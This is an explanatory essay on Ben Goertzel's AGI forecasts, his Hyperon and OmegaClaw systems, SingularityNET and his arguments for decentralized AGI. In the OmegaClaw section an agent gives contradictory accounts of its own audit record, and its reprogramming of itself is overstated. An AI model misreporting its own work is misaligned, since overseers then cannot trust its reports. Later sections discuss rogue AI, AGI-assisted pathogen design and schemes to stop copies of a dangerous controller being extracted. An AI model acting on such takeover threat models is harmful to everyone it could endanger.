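# Ben Goertzel on Theories of Everything: paths to AGI, decentralized development and the case against AI doom

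## What are Goertzel's Theories of Everything recordings, and what does he predict in them?

Ben Goertzel is an American mathematician and AI researcher, born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966, who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can learn and reason across the full range of tasks that people can, though the field has no agreed test for it. Goertzel helped popularize the term. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, he told Shapira that his book *Artificial General Intelligence* "put that name on the map". He leads the AGI Society, which runs an annual AGI conference, and SingularityNET, a project he founded in 2017 to run AI services on a blockchain-based network with no central owner.

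Curt Jaimungal, who studied mathematical physics at the University of Toronto, hosts Theories of Everything, a podcast about physics, consciousness and AI. GBH's speaker profile, *Curt Jaimungal*, lists 500,000 subscribers for the show and guests including Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose. On the show's page, Jaimungal promises depth "even at the risk of limiting the audience", and Goertzel's appearances contain a fair amount of mathematics. Two are from 2023: a conference lecture, released on 4 April, and a conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, released on 17 October.

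Both date from the first year of ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. Its success had turned AGI from a fringe interest into a commercial goal. Goertzel was already looking past AGI to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every respect. He told Info-Tech Research Group that such a system could be far better than people at making creative leaps beyond what it knows. He thinks it obvious that physics allows this. He argued to Shapira that evolution did not make the cheetah the fastest possible runner, so there is no reason to think it made people the cleverest possible thinkers. He added that calculations of how much information a lump of matter could store and process come out many orders of magnitude above what a brain does. The argument establishes that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, but not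 how soon anyone could build it. Most of his forecasts concern that timing.

### The MindFest lecture

The April recording is a lecture rather than an interview. It is titled "AGI is 5 Years Away!" as a podcast and "The Unstoppable Rise of AGI" on YouTube. Goertzel gave the lecture at MindFest, a conference at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind. Susan Schneider, who led the conference, had invited Jaimungal's channel to film it.

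According to Video Highlight's *Ben Goertzel*, a machine-made summary of the opening minutes, Goertzel began by saying that the core ideas behind current AI are fairly old, though researchers have since improved them, and that nobody now disputes that massively superhuman AGI will come. He focused on how to get from present systems to human-level ones. He credited ChatGPT and similar systems with a kind of generality, but attributed it to their training data, since a system trained on the whole web can look very general to any one person without going far beyond what it has read. In his view, such systems lacked fundamental creativity and could not sustain precise reasoning. He said a poem from ChatGPT may look original, but it would take something like archaeology to find out how many similar poems already exist online.

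According to the chapter headings published by Theories of Everything, the rest of the recording begins with nine minutes on GPT and jobs, followed by "The 5-year Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Goertzel then discusses intelligence under the heading "Definition of 'intelligence' doesn't matter", followed by a mathematical definition of self-transcendence, roughly a mind's capacity to outgrow itself. The longest chapter, at fourteen minutes, covers three routes to AGI, which start from cognition, the brain and chemistry respectively.

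The lecture then becomes more technical. One chapter covers Galois connections, which are pairs of maps between two ordered sets, f in one direction and g in the other, such that f(a) ≤ b exactly when a ≤ g(b). Each map is the best approximation to an inverse of the other, and computer scientists use such pairs to derive an efficient procedure from a statement of the problem. Goertzel next discusses hardware, including neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the signalling of neurons. He follows this with a short chapter called "Super AGI will overshadow humanity" and then one on the infinity groupoid, a structure made of objects, reversible transformations between them, reversible transformations between those transformations, and so on indefinitely.

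The closing chapters start with "There are no limitations to AI development", move on to social intelligence and embodied collaboration, and end with the Robot College Test. Under this test, Goertzel proposes, a machine should count as an AGI once it can enrol at a university and earn a degree as a human student would. The heading about limits is stronger than his own reasoning supports, because in arguing for superintelligence he accepts that the laws of physics set a limit, though a very distant one.

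Another heading is "GPT will make 95% of jobs obsolete". The best guide to what he meant is an interview he gave to the news agency AFP in Rio de Janeiro a month later, where he used a lower number. "You could probably obsolete maybe 80% of jobs that people do", he said, as quoted by Daily Sabah, and he thought this possible without AGI. He said ChatGPT itself would not do it, but systems of the same nature would, and he expected those systems within a few years. He thought so because most people's jobs do not call for great creativity or big leaps, as he told ZDNET in *Future ChatGPT versions could replace a majority of work people do today*. The claim therefore fits with his low opinion of LLMs as a path to AGI, since a machine could do most paid work while falling well short of general intelligence.

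Both percentages are guesses, and Goertzel called the 80% figure one. They describe what machines could do, although the "will" in the chapter heading blurs the difference between that and what employers will do. Goertzel named two defects in LLMs, poor creativity and poor sustained reasoning, but his argument about jobs addresses only the first. An accountant may never need an original idea but does need to keep a long calculation straight, so the forecast depends on later systems fixing the second defect. He told AFP that machines taking over jobs would be a benefit, since people can find better things to do than work for a living. He was worried about the transition, when machines take over one occupation after another, and according to the Observer-Reporter, he said he did not know how to solve the social problems of that period.

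### The conversation with Joscha Bach

The October recording runs for two hours. Bach created MicroPsi, a computer model of how emotion and motivation shape thought, and later founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. He and Goertzel already knew each other. Jim Rutt recalls in *EP 334 Worldviews*, a 2026 interview with Bach, that Goertzel told him to read Bach's book. The two disagree about consciousness, Goertzel as a panpsychist and Bach as a functionalist, and they state these positions most fully outside the recording.

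Panpsychism is the view that everything has some element of consciousness. In *Consciousness, panpsychism, and AGI*, Goertzel calls it almost obvious. He thinks consciousness belongs to existence in the way that space and time do, and he is more interested in why his brain has so much more of it than his hat. He points to the brain's organization: it has complex feedback loops, models itself, and responds very differently to slightly different stimuli. Functionalists explain the mind by organization alone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines functionalism as the view that mental states depend on how a system functions and not on the particular material it is made of. The computational version adds that the functions that matter are computations, so silicon could also have a mind. Bach holds a theory of this kind. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes it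 as the claim that consciousness is a process that pulls the partly conflicting models in a mind into one consistent whole, and that a computer with enough resources could run the same process.

Bach's main complaint against panpsychism, he told Rutt, is that nobody can state it precisely. Physicists have simple formal expressions for a particle's mass and energy, but he sees no equivalent for its consciousness. He adds that his consciousness goes when he squishes his brain, but not when he squishes anything else. This second point is a weak objection to Goertzel's view, since a panpsychist can reply that a wrecked brain has only dropped to the hat's level of consciousness. The first is harder to answer. Goertzel proposes to wire his brain to the hat, or to an AI, and have other people join the link to check what he feels. But a functionalist would also expect someone wired to a hat to feel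 next to nothing, so that result would not show which view is right. The engineering also depends little on the answer. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel remarks that some of his own collaborators are functionalists, and that they can study the structures of human-like consciousness together without agreeing on what consciousness ultimately is.

The recordings are a poor source for Goertzel's views that AGI should be decentralized, with no single company or state in control, and that superintelligence will probably not kill everyone. In the lecture, the chapter on super-AGI overshadowing humanity lasts about two and a half minutes, and no chapter heading concerns ownership. The conversation with Bach is mainly about minds and how to build them. Goertzel argued for both views at length elsewhere, including in a 2010 blog post on what he called the Singularity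 Institute's "Scary Idea", a later essay against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the debate with Shapira.

### The forecasts

Goertzel has been putting dates on AGI for about twenty years. Around 2007 he gave several talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", but AGI had not arrived ten years later. According to the episode notes for Theories of Everything's *Ben Goertzel*, he said in the 2023 MindFest lecture that AGI was five years away, which would mean 2028. He was vaguer the following month, when he told AFP that AGI was "years rather than decades" away, according to eNCA's *AI could replace 80% of jobs 'in next few years'*. In his 2026 debate with Shapira he predicted AGI in about 2029, but said it could come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. His estimate has moved by roughly a year since 2023, a much better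 record than his first forecast's, though the predicted date has not yet arrived.

Goertzel expects significantly superhuman systems six to twelve months after human-level AGI, and systems far beyond those after another year or two. He told Shapira that an AGI as good at programming as present trends suggest could rewrite its own software to run ten or a hundred times more efficiently on the same machines. Adjustments to chip factories might bring a similar gain over the following year or two, and entirely new hardware could come later. He thinks the AGI's own caution would keep this from happening in a week, since it might hesitate to tamper with itself much as a person would hesitate to take a soldering iron to their own brain. An arms race between states could remove that caution, and he would like to avoid one. In this argument, he treats efficiency and intelligence as nearly the same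 quantity. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would let an AGI think a hundred times faster or run as a hundred copies, but it is less certain how much more intelligent it would become.

Goertzel takes the 2029 date from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Kurzweil fitted curves to data on the growth of computing power and estimated that an ordinary desktop or server would match the capability of a human brain in 2029. He assumed that software would catch up by then. Kurzweil also predicted that the singularity, the point where one laptop outthinks the whole human species, would come in 2045. Goertzel accepted the 2029 date at the time but thought 2045 was too late, because an AGI able to improve itself would speed up progress.

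Goertzel trusts the method because it leaves so little to judgement. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 that people would try exactly hard enough to reach AGI in 2029, if its arrival depends on their effort. Goertzel replied that investors put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself in practice, and then invest more. He said they did this throughout the period Kurzweil measured, so the curves already reflect it.

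Goertzel uses the same reasoning to explain the missed date. The title of his talks made the forecast conditional on really trying, and in his view the people who controlled the resources did not do so until ChatGPT startled them. This explanation is fair as far as it goes, and Shapira gave him a point for it, but it makes the old forecast nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be blamed on a lack of effort. By Goertzel's own account, trillion-dollar companies and governments are now pursuing AGI, so the condition is met. Ten years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2032, at the outer edge of the range he gave Shapira. If AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, he will not be able to blame a lack of effort again.

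Kurzweil's curves give a date for the hardware, but the forecast is weaker on whether the software will catch up in time. Shapira noted that the forecasting site Metaculus has come round to similar dates, but this agreement is not an independent check on the software assumption. Goertzel does not believe that scale alone will supply what is missing, and told Shapira that "you can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems". He is confident in 2029 because he also believes that the ideas an AGI needs already exist in the history of the field and that the remaining work is to combine them properly.

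## Why does Goertzel think language models are not enough, and what would he build?

Goertzel was already criticizing language models in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when he discussed his essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI" on Jim Rutt's podcast. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, he thought that deep neural networks, which include LLMs, could be a useful part of an AGI but could not become one without other architectures and ideas.

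He gave an example that he thought came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. Someone asked a network how to get a large table through a small door, and it suggested using a table saw. A table saw is a bench with a blade sticking up through it, not a saw for cutting up tables. The network's training data included carpentry manuals that explain this, but Goertzel thought the network only worked with sequences of words and never built a model of the world they describe.

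In his view, such a network stores a huge catalogue of particular patterns, weighted by context, and answers a new question by combining the relevant ones rather than by finding a short general rule behind them. Learning theory connects finding concise abstractions with handling unfamiliar situations, so he expected these networks to do badly outside their training data. For the same reason, he complained at MindFest that GPT-type systems lack creativity and sustained, precise reasoning. In the subtitle of a January 2023 post, Goertzel credited ChatGPT with "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress toward human-level AGI. In October 2024 he called o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, a big step but "Not Exactly Towards AGI".

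By 2026 he was emphasizing memory and learning more. He told Shapira that LLMs are bad at grounding their reasoning in observed reality, which is part of why they make things up, and bad at remembering past episodes and long-term facts. He also objected that companies train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) and serve the frozen model until the next version is ready. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. If engineers kept training it on new material, it would tend to lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Brains learn and use what they have learned at the same time. Goertzel thinks an AGI will need this kind of continual learning, and he regards the external memory stores that companies now attach to LLMs as a sensible product decision but a poor route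 to AGI.

This puts him between two camps. Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think LLMs lead away from AGI, while others expect scale and a few additions to be enough. Goertzel would keep the LLM as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that a separate, central system consults. He and Bach argued about whether deep networks needed so much help while on a beach near Goertzel's home in 2022, and the essay grew out of that conversation. Goertzel told Rutt, a year before he and Bach recorded their conversation for Theories of Everything, that Bach had not made up his mind but was more inclined to think that scaled-up networks might be enough.

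### Three routes

Of the essay's three routes, brain simulation copies nature most closely. Goertzel would use far more realistic neurons than those in an LLM, with chaotic firing patterns, and would add glia, the brain's other main type of cell. He has worked in computational neuroscience several times, and each time concluded that the instruments were not good enough. Researchers cannot yet record activity across large areas of the cortex in enough detail to see how a brain forms an abstract idea. Simulating a hundred billion realistic neurons at a reasonable cost would probably also require new chips.

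Artificial chemistry starts further back, with the processes that gave rise to life. Small programs stand in for molecules. One program acts on another to produce a third, which can react with others, and the hope is that self-sustaining networks of programs will form and evolve. Walter Fontana tried this decades ago under the name algorithmic chemistry, with interesting but limited results. Goertzel would speed it up with an AI observer, a learning algorithm that would pick out the hundred most promising of 10,000 simulated vats and refill the worst ones with variations on the contents of the best. A faithful simulation of early chemistry would need an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody knows how much the abstract version would need.

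The cognitive route copies what a mind does and ignores most of the biology, much as aircraft designers kept wings but gave up flapping. The builder lists the mind's main functions, such as perception, planning, memory for facts and memory for procedures, and finds a good algorithm for each. The difficult part is connecting them. Goertzel wants the algorithms to share their intermediate results, so that when one fails to make progress, another can supply what it lacks. He calls this cognitive synergy. He expects this route to reach AGI first. It can also use methods from the other two routes, such as brain-like networks for vision or artificial chemistry for generating new ideas.

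### Inside Hyperon

Hyperon, his version of the cognitive route, is a new design for OpenCog, which his team released as open-source software in 2008. Its central component is the Atomspace, a store of knowledge that Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, describe as a metagraph. An ordinary graph consists of points joined in pairs by links, but a link in a metagraph can join any number of items, including other links. The Atomspace can therefore hold the statement "Tom is a cat" and record that Ann doubts it by linking her doubt to the whole statement.

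Programs that work on this store are written in MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. Its basic operation is pattern matching. In an example from the paper, the Atomspace contains three expressions: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, and Sophia is a robot. A program searches for everything that fits the pattern "$x is a robot", where $x is a blank, and supplies "I know $x the robot" as a template for the answer. The system finds the one expression that fits, fills the blank with Sophia, and returns "I know Sophia the robot". Stored expressions can contain blanks too, so a general rule and a particular fact can match each other.

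MeTTa programs are expressions in the Atomspace, so a program can search for, inspect and rewrite other programs or itself. Alexey Potapov, one of the language's designers, says Hyperon was not built as a Python library because the system could not reason about Python code as it reasons about its own knowledge. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), Goertzel describes MeTTa as the lowest level of Hyperon's thinking, the language in which it would both learn new ways to represent knowledge and store the algorithms that do the learning.

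Exact matching does not help with facts that are only probably true. For those, Hyperon has Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a set of rules for reasoning with uncertain statements. The deduction rule takes the strength of the link from A to B and of the link from B to C, and estimates the strength of a link from A to C:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)·(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the probability that an A is also a B, and s_B and s_C are the shares of Bs and Cs in the whole population. Suppose that half the people in a town are students (s_B = 0.5), 60% of the townspeople own a bicycle (s_C = 0.6), 90% of the students own one (s_BC = 0.9), and 80% of the chess club are students (s_AB = 0.8). We can estimate the share of club members who own a bicycle by adding the students and non-students who do. Students with bicycles make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the club. They make up 0.5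 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the town, so non-students with bicycles make up the remaining 0.15. Since non-students are half the town, 30% of them own a bicycle. They are a fifth of the club, so non-students with bicycles make up about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of it. The estimated total is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

The formula follows from ordinary probability theory plus one assumption, that club members who are students are as likely to cycle as other students, and members who aren't are as likely to cycle as other non-students. The four numbers don't guarantee this, since a small club could satisfy all of them and have no cyclists. One such error may not matter, but a long chain of deductions can accumulate many. The system also has to choose which of its millions of statements to combine. Hyperon gives each item an importance value, which rises and falls with use, and reasons mostly with the important ones.

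Evolutionary program search produces candidates that logic alone would not. The system generates a population of small programs, scores them on a task, then alters and recombines the best to make the next generation. Goertzel's teams have used this to learn procedures and invent new concepts, which the logical part of the system can then test.

Rutt objected that this sounds like the symbolic AI of the 1980s, when programmers tried to write down everything a machine needed to know and found too many exceptions. Goertzel replied that the old approach combined logic with two bad practices, ignoring uncertainty and entering knowledge by hand, and that Hyperon keeps only the logic. He added that neural networks are just as old and worked badly until computers and datasets grew, and that he expects logic and evolutionary search to succeed eventually too.

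That comparison is weaker than it looks. Neural networks benefited so much from modern hardware because they mostly multiply large matrices, which graphics chips do very fast. Searching a graph is a different kind of work, and Goertzel and colleagues say that the old OpenCog was considerably slower than neural network software. In 2022 he was helping to design a chip for graph matching, but it suited graphs that stay the same for a while. A system keeps changing its graph as it reasons, so the chip would help least with reasoning, which is where Hyperon most needs the speed.

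### Predictive coding

Goertzel would also change how the neural networks inside Hyperon learn. Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation. The training program measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, so every correction depends on the error at the output.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and passes on only the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The layers adjust their activity to shrink these differences, and each connection then changes according to what is happening at its own two ends. Goertzel became interested in a version developed by Alex Ororbia at the Rochester Institute of Technology. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that it seemed to work better than backpropagation and could handle realistic neurons that backpropagation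 cannot. He also hoped it would produce networks whose internal structure was easier to connect to the Atomspace.

Local learning of this kind suits a system that has to learn while in use, because the system doesn't have to stop for a separate training run. It does not prevent forgetting by itself, since a connection that adjusts to new input can still lose what it stored earlier. Goertzel predicted that Ororbia's method, combined with more realistic neurons, would generalize better from less data. He called this a hypothesis and spoke of testing it over the next couple of years. In 2026 his team still listed predictive coding as something to add to its main agent.

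### OmegaClaw

That agent is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, calls the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can chat with. It borrows its design from OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an LLM act on a user's computer. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a dozen or so of TypeScript. An LLM handles the conversation, a loop written in MeTTa keeps the agent working between messages, and the Atomspace is its memory.

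Goertzel's plans for the agent come closer to the oracle arrangement he described to Shapira. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a machine summary of a video about a design he produced in February 2026, lists the design's main parts. Context Frames record the state of a task, such as its goals and evidence, so that this information is not stored only in the text an LLM is currently reading. Module Spaces give LLMs, logical reasoners and other tools a common interface, and rules in MeTTa determine which of them to use at a given moment.

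Most of the evidence that OmegaClaw works comes from one conversation. Goertzel used several LLMs to write a mathematical paper about when honesty benefits an intelligent agent, and gave the paper to an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. The agent objected that the paper assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. The agent cited an earlier audit in which five of its seven beliefs about itself turned out to be inflated, and said only a colleague's challenge had exposed them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem on compulsory audits, which includes a term, θ, for the share of hidden errors that an audit finds. The agent then estimated θ from its own history.

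Goertzel was impressed that the agent had connected abstract mathematics to its own record. The objection is good, but the estimate conflicts with the agent's earlier account. The agent now said the colleague had caught two of seven, giving a θ of about 0.286, but it had earlier credited him with catching five. Goertzel does not mention the discrepancy. He also writes in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but in its last reported message on the subject, the agent said the new audit code was not yet running in its main loop. He complains about slips like these in LLMs, and an ordinary LLM was handling the conversation. He says the agent made only light use of Hyperon's reasoning, so we can't tell from the exchange how much the Atomspace added.

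To find out, someone would have to run the same LLM with and without the Atomspace on the same tasks. In a later post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes experiments of this kind. His team would add one mechanism at a time and compare the new agent with the old one under matched conditions. Some trials would start both versions from the same state, give them the same sequence of experiences, and measure how fast they learn and how much they forget. These trials would directly test his claim about continual learning. He admits the team does not yet have the tests it needs. He also says one impressive demonstration should not count as progress, which would rule out the Max Botnick conversation.

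### The test from GPT-6 Astra

LLM companies, meanwhile, have plenty of measured results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A week later the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that Brockman had named no definition or test. It compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

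The results count against Goertzel's 2023 criticism because they show that these systems can sustain precise reasoning, whatever else they lack. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days of the release, OpenAI also announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof.

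ARC-AGI-3 bears on the older claim about world models. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the organization behind the benchmark as saying that Astra built "the most precise symbolic model of novel environments we've seen". A system that does this is doing more than matching sequences of words, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. Marcus doubts that the ability will carry over to open-ended tasks in the real world, and says that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra works.

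OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on the same benchmark with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This supports Goertzel's view that an LLM needs external memory. But preserving the model's own reasoning was enough, without a metagraph or a new learning algorithm.

Goertzel had a reply to results like these before Astra appeared. He told Shapira that the systems doing well in mathematics and programming are already hybrids, joining an LLM to a proof checker or code interpreter that supplies the grounding the LLM lacks. He pointed to the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which contained about 600,000 lines of conventional software around the model. Marcus similarly argues that Astra's symbolic models vindicate his long campaign for combining neural networks with symbols.

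The reply supports only the modest claim that an LLM with no tools or outside memory is not an AGI. Few people now build such systems, and if every success of an LLM with tools counts as a success for hybrids, no such success can count against Goertzel's view. The reply also overstates the proof checker's role. A checker can reject bad steps but cannot generate good ones, and in the Navier–Stokes case the formal verification came after the model had found the proof. Goertzel could reasonably answer that proposing ideas and discarding the failures is how evolution creates things, but OpenAI would still have achieved this with an LLM at the centre, where he says an LLM should not be.

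His stronger claim, that a system with frozen weights will not become an AGI, is still open, and his own Robot College Test could settle it. The AGI Society lists the test, among other proposals, as the Robot Student Test. A degree takes years and later courses build on earlier ones, so a student has to keep learning and remember what it learned. Goertzel told Rutt that a system with enough training data and computing power might master any particular task without general intelligence. A company could also train a model on old exam papers, so the course would have to include material that was new to the machine. If a model with frozen weights and a good set of notes could earn the degree anyway, it would pass his test for AGI without the continual learning he considers necessary.

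## Would AGI be safer if no one owned it?

Goertzel told Shapira that when the web appeared, he became convinced that AI would emerge there as a system with no central owner, its parts running on machines all over the world. SingularityNET is his attempt to build the infrastructure for this.

### The marketplace

So far SingularityNET is mainly a marketplace for AI services. A developer with a speech translation program, for example, runs it on a server of their choice, next to a small SingularityNET program that checks for payment and passes requests through. They list the service in a registry on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no single operator can rewrite it. Buyers can search the registry by organization, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's code repository. SoftwareOne, a software reseller, says most services let buyers make a few requests for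 free.

The buyer can also be a program. An AI agent writing a market report could find the translator in the registry, pay for it and use the result without human involvement. To pay, the buyer deposits tokens in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them under fixed rules. With each request the buyer authorizes a slightly larger total, and the seller later collects the latest total in one transaction. This avoids putting every small payment on the blockchain separately, which would be slow and expensive.

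This decentralizes the catalogue and the payments, but not the AI. The developer still runs the translator, and can alter it, switch it off or keep its code secret. Spreading a single AGI across machines owned by many people is much harder, and SingularityNET and its partners are building a new blockchain for it.

### From the token sale to OpenBGI

SingularityNET launched its token, then called AGI, on the Ethereum blockchain in 2017. Unlock Blockchain reported that the sale raised $36 million in one minute. About 20,000 people had registered to buy $361 million worth of tokens, and the company cut the list to 5,000. The company kept a reserve of tokens that it can use to pay developers, so the token both funds the project and serves as the marketplace's currency.

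In March 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the three began merging their tokens. Goertzel told Shapira that building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI. The organizations themselves did not merge. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explained that each would keep its own leadership, team and treasury, with no fixed duty to work with the others. The proposal put four founders on a governing council, with Goertzel as chief executive. Ocean left in October 2025 to regain control of its own token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

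The token's price is a poor guide to how much people use the network. Shapira put the token's total market value at $541 million during the 2026 debate. By 27 November it was $289.6 million, and the price was 96.4% below its peak, according to InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap*. Traders exchanged about $80 million worth in a single day, but people can trade the token without using any of the network's services. CoinClear, an anonymous review site, describes paid use of the marketplace as modest and its revenue as minimal after more than seven years. That is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Goertzel's own plans, which rely on future products to create demand for the token. He described to Shapira a professional paying $500 a month for an AI assistant, with the system converting the dollars into tokens so that the assistant could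 pay other agents for help.

Those agents would run on ASI:Chain, the alliance's own blockchain, whose contracts use Hyperon's language, MeTTa. The alliance opened a test version to developers in November 2025 (*ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents*, 2025). The chain was still at that stage in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026). Goertzel told Shapira to expect the launch around the end of 2026, and the main network does not appear to have started by early December.

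Goertzel has found that the work needs more computing power and more people, and he is setting up another organization, OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence). *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* describes a foundation that would hold the open-source code and the mission under rules nobody can revoke, and a company, OpenBGI Labs, that would earn money through joint ventures. He thinks OpenAI's commercial company took over from a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth", so he intends to give OpenBGI's nonprofit its own money and staff. This arrangement will be tested if Labs ever has a very profitable AGI and the foundation has to refuse it something. When he wrote, he was still looking for senior staff and investors.

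### Why many owners might be safer

Goertzel argues that companies ultimately seek returns for their shareholders and states seek their own dominance, so both put human welfare second. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he reasons that an AGI is far less likely to end up with a narrow, destructive goal if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. This is plausible for goals that most participants would object to, but less so for goals they share, such as a higher token price.

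It also assumes that the participants have comparable power. ASI:Chain's democratic mechanisms include delegated proof of stake, according to an interview published by DL Research. Token holders elect the operators who run the chain, and those with more tokens have more votes. At November's price, all the tokens in circulation cost less than $300 million. A government or large AI company could afford most of them, even if buying them raised the price several times over. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel accepts that large holders could capture the network. He would give weight to reputation as well as tokens and set constitutional limits on what a majority can do, but he calls this an unsolved engineering problem.

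He also thinks an open system is easier to check, for the same reasons that open-source software is often safer than closed software. By openness he means more than publishing a neural network's weights, which nobody can read. In Hyperon, an inspector could follow a chain of inferences or search the Atomspace. But this advantage comes from Hyperon's design rather than from the lack of an owner, since a company could run it on its own servers and inspect it just as closely. Decentralization would let outsiders inspect it too, which matters most when they distrust the owner.

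Goertzel is most worried about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when machines would already be very capable but people could still use them for their own ends. He asked Shapira whether it was more frightening for groups in every country to use such systems for their own purposes, or for Trump, Xi and Putin each to control a large one. He would like a wise and democratic world government to manage the process, but he doesn't expect one in the next few years.

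Mass unemployment could make these years worse. Goertzel expects rich countries to introduce some kind of basic income, but asks who will pay for one in the Central African Republic. He fears that countries unable to afford it will face terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and that an early AGI would then develop in a violent world. Decentralization addresses the threat from dictators better than it addresses unemployment. A clerk in Bangui who loses a job to a machine would benefit from an ownerless network only by holding tokens or having a service to sell on it.

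Goertzel expects that once superintelligence arrives, the separate AIs will form a mindplex, a network of minds more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind. He says Yudkowsky coined the word for him, probably on a mailing list they both used. AIs could exchange pieces of their minds directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into speech or email. He thinks there is a strong mathematical argument that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things, so cooperation should prevail.

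That argument concerns what a group can achieve, but each member may still do better by taking what the others share and keeping its own discoveries secret. Cooperation among AIs also doesn't imply cooperation with people, who can't exchange pieces of their minds and would have little to contribute. Goertzel partly accepts this. When Shapira asked about a mindplex of selfish AIs, Goertzel agreed that a malevolent one was possible. He relies on developers to make the first AGIs care about humans and other sentient beings, which they could also do if the system had one owner.

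### Balance and copying

Shapira liked the idea of decentralized AI but could not see how it would work in practice. He asked what would keep many separate parties in balance if they all had extremely powerful AI, and later whether one of them was likely to go rogue and try to conquer the rest. Goertzel's answer for the distant future was the mindplex. He thinks a rogue AI is more likely during the transition, but he argued that the realistic alternative, a few rulers with an AGI each, would be worse.

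This reply compares two dangers without showing how the many would restrain one another. In his later writing, Goertzel compares the network to an immune system in which thousands of independent observers spot attacks and share repairs. That could work against a computer virus, because people can patch software after the first machines fail. He admits it would not work well against an engineered disease, which nobody can recall. An attacker needs only a brief lead in one field, while defenders have to be ahead in all of them. He suggests that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the whole network might be enough to help a small group design a pathogen that kills most people.

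The same example makes the usual objection to open release especially serious. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it in private, and the developer can't take it back. Goertzel agrees that this is true of published neural networks, but he argues that a copy of his network's code would be worth much less than the live network, with its constantly growing shared knowledge and many cooperating agents.

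*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a way to make this true by design. Hyperon would learn which reasoning step to take next by recording which steps worked before. Goertzel expects the best guidance to come from combining lessons across many subjects. He would split this guidance, the most valuable part of the system, into secret pieces stored on many machines.

A simple version of secret sharing shows how that is possible. If the secret is the number 7, someone can draw a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at 7, then give each machine one point on the line. Any two machines can combine their points, redraw the line and find the 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the number, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can require fifty machines, or a thousand. With a related technique, multiparty computation, the machines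 can use their pieces to work out an answer together without reassembling the secret. Goertzel would have them reveal only the next reasoning step, so a thief who broke into one machine wouldn't get the complete controller.

He states the goal as a condition on the network, W:

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W)

Cap(W) is what the whole network can do, Fork(W) is the most an attacker with a given budget and time could extract from it, and θ is the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. His pathogen example implies a low θ, which makes the scheme difficult. If a tenth of the network's intelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, the scheme has to prevent every attacker from extracting that much.

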